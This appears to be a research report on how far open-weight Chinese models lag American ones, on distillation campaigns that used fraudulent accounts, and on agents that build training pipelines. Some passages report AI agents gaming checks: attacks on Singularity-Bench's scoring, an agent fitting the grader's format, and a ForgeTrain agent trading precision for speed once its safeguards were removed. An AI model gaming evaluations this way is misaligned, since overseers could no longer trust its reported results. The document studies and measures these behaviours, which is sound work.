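| ECI, as estimated by scaling01 | 155.5 | four to six months |
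| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | behind GPT-5.2 Pro | more than seven months |

K3 did worst at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, including one in which a model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

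Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model a rating of 1543 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private benchmark. This is close to Fable 5's 1574 and far above Kimi K2.6, which suggests that K3 can do well on tests its developers haven't seen. However, developers can train on similar office tasks without seeing the questions, and this kind of preparation is harder for FrontierMath.

The chip-code result is especially relevant to whether a downloadable model could help train the next one. Researchers need fast low-level code to try out a new architecture at reasonable cost, and K3 was about as good at writing it as any model on the market. Moonshot also released a technical report, software for fast attention calculations and for communication between chips, and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Developers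 less advanced than Moonshot could therefore copy some of its engineering as well as its weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It posted the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the same K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

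The extra training helped a lot on some tests and very little on others. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two versions using Artificial Analysis's results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical command-line work, the score rose from 13% to 67%, higher than the scores of some of the strongest American models. On a test of research-level physics, it rose from 23% to 25%. Moonshot's own figures for scientific work at the command line put K3.1 Pro at 38%, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

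This is a large-scale example of Nesov's worry that released weights can become more capable later. The pretrained model behind K3 had been public for only a few months when more post-training turned a poor command-line agent into one of the best. Moonshot did the post-training itself, with its own training environments and a lot of compute, so the example doesn't show that an outsider with the weights could have done the same.

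Most measurements from the autumn give lags of around half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October, when the best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also lists about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

AISI tracks the lag in hacking ability in particular, because that is how long defenders have to prepare. In July it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In December it tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Moonshot released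 K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to everyone has increased.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. K3.1 Pro might otherwise have scored even higher on hacking tests, so its results on them may make it look further behind in general ability than it is.

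### Models that the leaders hold back

These lags are measured between public releases, but a laboratory has a model for some time before the public does. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also suggest that Anthropic may have finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably distilled from Mythos. Moonshot must also spend some time on testing, so only the difference between the companies' delays adds to the lag. scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month, though it could add several months for a model that worries its developer as much as Mythos did.

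Mythos also shows how a follower can look closer to the frontier than it is. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it publicly. It has no official ECI, but scaling01 estimates it at about 161, more than five points above K3. Including it would not change K3's lag behind the models it has already matched, but it would change the estimate of how long followers need to reach the real frontier. If both countries' trends continue, scaling01 expects Chinese models to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months.

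AISI's December result suggests that this forecast is too long for hacking, where Moonshot matched a later Mythos model in about five months. The forecast could still be right for general ability. K3.1 Pro's weak results in science and physics are consistent with Moonshot catching up quickly on the skills it trains hardest and slowly on the rest.

### Reliability over long tasks

Benchmark scores also don't capture some differences that users notice. Lambert finds open models less robust, for instance at keeping track of a lot of text, and says users have to restart them more often than Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 scores higher on the tests they chose. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

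K3 could also be slow and expensive. On AA-Briefcase, it averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That hardly matters for a single report, but it matters more for an agent overseeing a two-month pretraining run, where a model that loses track of what it has already tried could waste chip time worth far more than the salaries it saves.

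## Learning from a rival's outputs: the distillation campaigns of 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. If distillation is the main reason these companies have kept up, their short lags over the past two years mostly reflect easy access to the leaders' outputs, and are much weaker evidence of how well the companies can train models on their own.

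### How one model learns from another

In distillation, researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from its outputs the student. The original technique, from 2015, uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, training reduces the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{v} p_T(v) \log p_S(v)$$

where *v* runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary, and *p*_T and *p*_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each one. If the teacher gives 60% to "rises" and 30% to "grows", the student learns that either word would do and that the first is more likely.

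Companies that sell access to a model don't expose enough information for this, as Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). A rival sees only the text, so it trains the student to predict the tokens that the teacher wrote. The sum above reduces to a single term, and the student learns less from each token.

A model can learn much more from a rival's outputs when they include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. After training on questions and final answers alone, the model scored 3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After training on worked solutions from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it scored 52% to 55%. The gain was much smaller on MATH, a harder test, where the score rose from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Before this training,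 the model had scored about 1% on each test, so some of the improvement on GSM8K may have come from learning to set out a solution.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, write tasks for it to practise on, or demonstrate how an agent works. A record of a coding session, for example, shows which files the agent opened, which tests it ran and what it did when they failed.

The student's developer still needs a pretrained model and a cluster to train it on, and still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that most of the compute in this kind of training goes to generating the student's attempts, and that another model's attempts can't replace them.

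Distillation can make the reinforcement learning more productive, though. Under the scoring rule that DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because they all earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but if its chance per attempt is 10%, that rises to 81%. A student that has picked up a little from a teacher's solutions can therefore learn from many more problems during reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation was better at raising the chance of at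 least one success in many attempts. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either alone, although the researchers had the resources to test the combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### What the American companies reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic linked the traffic to the companies through internet addresses and request metadata. For Moonshot, one of the three, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

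In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes what the operators were seeking.

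| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, agent work |

DeepSeek is the best known of the four, but its campaign was tiny. Lambert expects that it had a negligible effect on the company's next model. For comparison, DeepSeek had finished training R1 with about 800,000 examples, most of which it produced with its own models.

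The Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba campaigns could transform a model's post-training but not replace its pretraining. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together and roughly 290 to 720 billion for Alibaba. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an open model, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. The high estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, 400 billion tokens, is less than 3% of what the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model.

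Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Google attributed the attempts on its models to researchers and companies around the world.

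### The September advisory

In a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further than the companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and said it greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

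The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of this work. Scale is good evidence that the companies found the data useful, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without it. The advisory contains no estimate of that difference, or of the time or money the companies saved.

Some of the details are also puzzling. The agencies list a dozen models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but several, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025 and could have contributed only to later updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

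The most striking claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made a similar claim in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). But Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher.

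Moonshot could have collected some data in that time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Moonshot had almost certainly finished pretraining K3 before Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last part of K3's development. Older Claude models, which the agencies say Moonshot had been querying since at least mid-2025, are more plausible sources of training data.

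### The Chinese response

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and also defended the practice as widespread, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

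Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). They made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) mentions that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, however, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

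Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

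### Main reason or one factor among several

An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for instance, supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

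Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful attempt to quantify the benefit of distillation. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and the paper examines whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

The clearest data come from DeepSeek, which trained several Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94% on MATH and 62% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 itself scored 97% and 72%. Reaching the student's scores through more pretraining would have taken several times as much compute for GPQA and at least hundreds of times as much for MATH. Smaller students benefited less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on GPQA.

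Such large savings on single tests probably exaggerate the benefit for general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best comparable open models on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold saving, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

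That estimate describes what distillation can do for a company that uses it well, but distillation may be becoming less important. Lambert explains that developers mainly use a rival's outputs early in post-training, as the first examples for the model to imitate. This is also why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. As developers have expanded the reinforcement learning that follows, these examples have contributed less to final performance. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

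*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, makes a stronger case against the American view. Millidge argues that cutting Chinese developers off from American models wouldn't slow them much, because reinforcement learning produces the big improvements and they can get the initial examples elsewhere. American laboratories pay human experts to write solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Millidge says that Chinese developers, like Zyphra, use models because models are much cheaper than people. He also points to R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any initial examples.

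R1-Zero is good evidence that a developer can manage without a teacher's reasoning, but it was less readable than R1 and took more work to reach the same result. It also doesn't rule out indirect help from model-written reasoning in the training data. Millidge himself doubts that any developer can now remove all of it, because there is so much on the internet.

Chinese models' strengths don't show how much distillation contributed, either. Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong at agent work and coding, which the campaigns targeted, and weak at research-level physics. Heavy reliance on distillation would produce this pattern, but reinforcement learning would produce much the same one, because programs can check code easily and developers can buy plenty of training environments for it.

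On balance, the evidence suggests that distillation is one important factor among several. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if copying a rival's outputs were enough. The companies are also good at reinforcement learning, a skill they can't copy from a rival's outputs. But MiniMax and Alibaba are unlikely to have gone to so much trouble for a trivial benefit. Nobody has published a comparison of the same frontier-scale model trained with and without a rival's data.

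### What past lags can and cannot predict

The answer affects how to interpret open models' lag of four months or more behind closed ones. If distillation explains most of it, followers have kept up because the leaders sold them access to good teacher models. An agent that could run a training pipeline wouldn't replace those models, so followers that lost access might fall further behind, however good their agents were. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because the big technology companies have their own data.

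If distillation explains little of the lag, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have kept up mostly through their own skill, and an agent would supply skill they already have. Either way, their record is a poor guide to what an agent would do for a newcomer with plenty of chips but no experienced team.

A developer that relied on distillation alone would also stay behind the developer of its teacher model. It can't start until the teacher is available, and then it has to collect the data and train on it while the leader works on the next model. Leaders can lengthen the delay by withholding their best models. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, but it hadn't released that model to the public, so Alibaba was presumably learning from weaker ones. The Shanghai researchers warned in their paper that developers who rely too heavily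 on distillation could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

A student model can sometimes overtake its teacher if the student's developer adds enough training beyond distillation. Lambert cites Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic already had the skill and infrastructure to improve on what the teacher provided.

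Access to a strong model can also help with the engineering. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write, analyse and refine its internal software. In that case, Claude did some of the engineering as well as supplying the training data.

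## Agents that build and run a training pipeline

MiniMax's engineers still ran their pipeline themselves, but in 2026 several groups gave agents a goal, some chips and a deadline, and let them build or run part of a pipeline alone. The agents could use any published method they knew, so these tests measure how well agents know and apply published methods, not whether they can rediscover secret ones.

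### Singularity-Bench

The broadest test is *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, NVIDIA and elsewhere released in November. Its six tasks range from pretraining a language model to managing a cluster that serves finished models. For each task, the agent gets a minimal starting program and 4 to 12 hours. It has no internet access and must write most of the main components itself. The researchers then compare the agent's work with mature human-built software on the same hardware.

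In the pretraining task, the agent has 12 hours on one machine with four GB300s, a recent NVIDIA chip. It starts from nanoGPT, a short program for training small language models, and about 8 million web documents already split into tokens. It chooses the model's size and architecture, the optimizer and the numerical precision. The score is the finished model's perplexity on 4,007 documents that the agent hasn't seen:

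$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

where *L* is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. For the human baseline, the researchers trained a model for the same 12 hours with the published recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. It reached 14.17. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, reached 12.77, which corresponds to a fall in loss from about 2.65 to 2.55.

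| Task | Human-built baseline | Baseline score | Opus 5.5 | Best open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.60 (Kimi K3) |
| Mid-training (accuracy after a fixed round of reinforcement learning) | PRISM data mixture | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.155 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Post-training (share of coding tasks solved) | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.442 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
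| Serving a large model (simulated dollars per chip-hour) | SGLang | 8.18 | 11.52 | 0.75 (GLM 5.3) |
| Building a coding agent's software | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.421 (Kimi K3) |
| Managing a cluster (speed and completion of requests) | NVIDIA Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.469 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

The Singularity-Index divides each of an agent's scores *s* by the human score *h* and averages the results:

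$$I = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{s_i}{h_i}$$

The researchers invert the ratio for perplexity and count a failed task as zero. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and was the only one of 11 agents to match or beat the human baseline on every task. The other ten averaged 0.60.

More than half of Opus 5.5's margin above 1 comes from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, where it scored 1.8 times the baseline. Much of that advantage came from matching the test's format. Every model in this task went through the same short round of reinforcement learning and then a test that cut off long answers. Opus 5.5 had trained its model to finish reasoning before the cutoff and to format answers as the graders expected, while the human recipe spent about half its tokens on raw web text and code. Noticing that format mattered took skill, but it doesn't make Opus 5.5 nearly twice as good at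 mid-training in general.

The pretraining result is more impressive, because Opus 5.5 got its lower perplexity with half the baseline's compute. It measured how fast the chips ran before choosing a model size, and started its main run after 44 minutes. It used Muon, a newer published optimizer, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of the run, while the baseline's final drop to zero took only the last 1.3%. But the baseline's OLMo 2 recipe comes from much longer runs, and an expert who adapted it to 12 hours on four chips would probably have closed some of the gap.

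The agents differed most in whether they could get fast code to run. The compiler they received didn't support the GB300. Five agents patched the compiler and got 795 to 923 trillion operations a second per chip. Five others fell back on slower code and got 307 to 513 trillion. Patches like this take know-how that newcomers typically lack, and the five agents managed it with nobody to ask and nothing to look up.

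Agents with this much freedom might also cheat, for instance by copying the test answers. Zhou and colleagues had other models invent and carry out attacks on the benchmark. Many succeeded under a standard testing system, but a stricter one that the team built caught every attack they tried.

### The agents that no company can withdraw

Eight of the 11 agents used open-weight models: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3, each in two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. These eight averaged 0.53, compared with 1.01 for the three closed agents. The best open-weight agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 0.70. Its model calls for all six tasks cost $4.36, compared with $425 for Opus 5.5.

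The average understates how useful the open-weight agents would be to a follower, because six of the eight scored zero on serving a large model, and a follower could download SGLang for free. Without that task, their average rises to 0.64. In pretraining, Kimi K3 beat the human baseline when it ran in Claude Code and came close in Codex. So a model that anyone can download can pretrain a small language model about as well as a published human recipe does on the same machine.

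The open-weight agents fell short at post-training. Each agent had to use reinforcement learning to make GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, a better coding agent. Before this training, the model solved 38% of the tasks. The human recipe raised that to 54%, and the closed agents raised it to 52% to 53%. Seven of the eight open-weight agents produced gains no larger than the noise in the test, and the eighth made the model worse.

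Some of the agents' mistakes were hard to see. Several agents submitted models after only one to four updates, while the human recipe used 108. Others stored parameters in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so small updates were lost to rounding. When this happens, training appears to run normally but the model learns nothing. One agent kept reloading an old learning rate with its saved state, and another trained part of the model but failed to export the result. An experienced engineer would know to check for all of these.

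The harness also mattered a great deal. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex. A follower with an open-weight model might therefore gain a lot from a better harness, without waiting for a better model. The researchers didn't test Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose extra post-training helped it most on this kind of command-line work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, had post-trained Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly.

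Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still called this a huge deal, because without Sol the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

The saving is therefore about four weeks of one skilled person's time. The result is good evidence that an agent can operate a leading laboratory's real pipeline, but OpenAI supplied the code, the data and a recipe it knew would work, none of which a rival renting Sol would get.

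OpenAI's own tests showed that designing a recipe was much harder for Sol. In these tests, described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave its models five hours and one chip to improve small base models on set benchmarks. Sol did better than its predecessor but often fell back on a few familiar strategies, and OpenAI concluded that Sol couldn't yet reliably design and carry out full post-training recipes across different models and goals. OpenAI put all three GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR, an independent evaluator, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Both judgements date from July, before Opus 5.5 came out.

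### Four agents and a raw base model

By the autumn, agents could design a decent training recipe for a small model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four copies of Opus 5.5 a machine with eight chips and told it to raise the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with no post-training, as high as possible. The score covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step tasks. The agents could train on public datasets but could not use a stronger model as a teacher.

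After 104 hours the agents had raised the score from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the model scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's scored 47.9.

The agents reached this result by combining known methods. Each agent first trained the base model on several hundred thousand worked examples, then used reinforcement learning. One agent found that its model repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't fix this, because during training the model picked tokens partly at random and rarely got stuck. The agent made a quarter of the training attempts use the most likely token every time and also used a new set of problems, and its score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Other agents copied the idea. The team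 then averaged the parameters of several agents' models, had the merged model write new solutions, and trained on the shortest correct ones.

The final model tied with Alibaba's only because it was far ahead on tasks with many steps. On the other five subjects, it trailed by one to two points on average. The reasoning version of Alibaba's model did much better than either, scoring 80.5 on the first set of tests and 63.0 on the second.

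The ban on teachers also still let in training data from stronger models. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples, which its publishers had distilled from stronger models. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in the agents' first training mixtures. The agents carefully inspected the format and difficulty of their examples but rarely checked whether the answers were right.

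Before the work began, people wrote starter code for the main training methods, removed test questions from the datasets, and built software to run jobs, score models and keep records. Without any research by the agents, the starter code reached 36.4. During the campaign the operators kept the machines running but gave no research advice.

The campaign cost about $11,800, of which 9% went to the agents' model calls. The score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. For a follower with a small model and a modest budget, such agents are a cheap substitute for a post-training team, at least up to the level of an ordinary commercial release from the previous year.

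### A contest against human teams

The closest comparison with people on a larger model comes from Amazon. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) entered an automated system in a public contest to post-train Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, to solve logic puzzles. The system ran for several weeks. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same working pipeline. One left it unchanged to show how much results varied by chance, and the others each tried a different kind of improvement. Another agent then compared the results and decided what to try in the next round.

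The final model scored 0.86, placing eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. The starting pipeline, which people wrote, already scored 0.80, so the agents added 0.06.

In the third round the agents raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by training on one type of puzzle where performance was weak, but the contest score rose by only 0.01. The system concluded that its internal test was no longer a good guide. In the final round it tried changes that might lower the internal score but raise the contest score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the contest score rose to its final level. Human researchers routinely make this kind of judgement, but earlier agents have been poor at it.

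But the system could see the public leaderboard after every round, and it needed that outside signal to discover its mistake. A developer training a new frontier model has no leaderboard that shows how good the model is. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. The system completed the process, but they had no human results to compare with, so those runs provide little evidence about quality.

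### Know-how turned into software

People can also build some of their know-how into tools for an agent. Yu and colleagues found that agents given only a command line made basic errors, such as preparing conversations in the wrong format for the model. They built a set of tools and rules that made the agent inspect its data, try a small run before a big one, evaluate in a standard way and keep a log. On PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one chip to improve a small model, the tools raised GPT-5.4's average from 23.2 to 26.9. They raised the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average by twice as much, from 12.1 to 19.6. The official human-made versions of the same small models averaged 51.1.

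A newer system, *TrainExplorer* (2026), almost closes the gap between a weaker agent and a stronger one. With it, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 35.7 on one of PostTrainBench's base models, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 in an ordinary harness. On another base model, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours GLM-5.2 because GPT-5.6 Sol had no such system, but a follower would be free to use one, and this sort of know-how is easy to copy once somebody has written it down.

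Agents can also write their own training frameworks to replace software such as Megatron-LM. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new frameworks from an empty folder, each for one combination of model and chip. The agent first had to reproduce the results of a trusted human-written framework bit for bit. It could then change the calculations to make them faster, but each change had to pass a real training run that checked speed and quality.

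The agents wrote all the code in the new frameworks, and nobody intervened once they had started. But people had supplied the trusted framework, a description of the model and hardware, and notes on which optimizations tend to help. They had also designed that sequence of tests and put it beyond the agents' reach. When the researchers removed these safeguards for one model, the agent sped up training by storing the optimizer's numbers less precisely, without establishing that the model would be as good.

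With the safeguards in place, every new framework was faster than the one it replaced. The improvement for ordinary models on NVIDIA's H100 chips was 5% to 9%, which would cut the compute bill by roughly as much, a small gain for a follower who can download Megatron-LM. Gains were larger on Huawei's Ascend chips, at 15% and 33% in tests on two chips, perhaps because engineers have spent less time tuning software for them. Agents may therefore help most where a developer has to use unfamiliar hardware. *ForgeSystem* (2026) extends the same approach to software for running trained models.

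An AI-written framework ran only part of the training of MiniCPM5-1B, the best-known model in the experiments. The researchers loaded a version that had already trained for 480,000 steps and used the new framework for the next 48,000, on 32 Ascend chips. The resulting model scored 38.2 on average, against 38.9 for one that finished training on the human-written framework. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* describes the released model's training, including another 400 billion tokens of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, but does not mention ForgeTrain. Only a much smaller model, with 130 million parameters, went through pretraining and post-training entirely on an AI-written framework, which GLM-5.2 wrote.

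### From four chips to a frontier run

No one has publicly shown an agent carrying out a frontier-scale pretraining run from start to finish. The best public evidence on pretraining comes from runs many thousands of times smaller.

In Singularity-Bench, Opus 5.5 trained a model with 0.68 billion parameters, not counting its token tables, on 21.6 billion tokens. The standard formula for training compute gives 6 × (0.68 × 10⁹) × (21.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Zhou and colleagues put the total at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP; the formula leaves out some computation, including that of the output layer, which is relatively large in such a small model.

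| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Opus 5.5's run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Singularity-Bench | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Smallest K2-Horizon model | 2.7 × 10²² | 225 |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2,600 |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 17,500 |
| A hypothetical frontier run | 10²⁶ | 830,000 |

The last row is only an illustration, because the leading companies no longer publish these figures. But even the largest K2-Horizon model would have taken about 20 years to train on Opus 5.5's four chips.

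Managing a bigger run also takes different skills, because hardware faults are rare on one machine but frequent across thousands. Meta's OPT-175B run restarted at least 105 times in about two months on 992 chips, or roughly once every 570 chip-days. At that rate, only about one in 300 runs on four chips for 12 hours would have a fault, while a two-month run on 10,000 chips would have about a thousand. Newer clusters are more reliable, and ordinary software handles most restarts, so an agent wouldn't have to deal with each one. It would still have to recognise the few caused by a mistake in the training method rather than a broken machine.

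Athanor's agents faced a mild version of this problem. The cloud platform took back three of their four machines during the campaign, and the software moved each agent to a new one. The interruptions destroyed only 23 chip-hours of work because the agents were running many separate jobs. In a large pretraining run, all the chips work on the same model, so losing one machine can stop the rest.

Other problems appear only in large models or long runs, and the K2 Team found that small experiments don't always predict what will work at a larger size. Opus 5.5 could test its choices on the same four chips it would use for the real run, but an agent in charge of a frontier run would have to extrapolate from much smaller experiments and decide how far to trust them.

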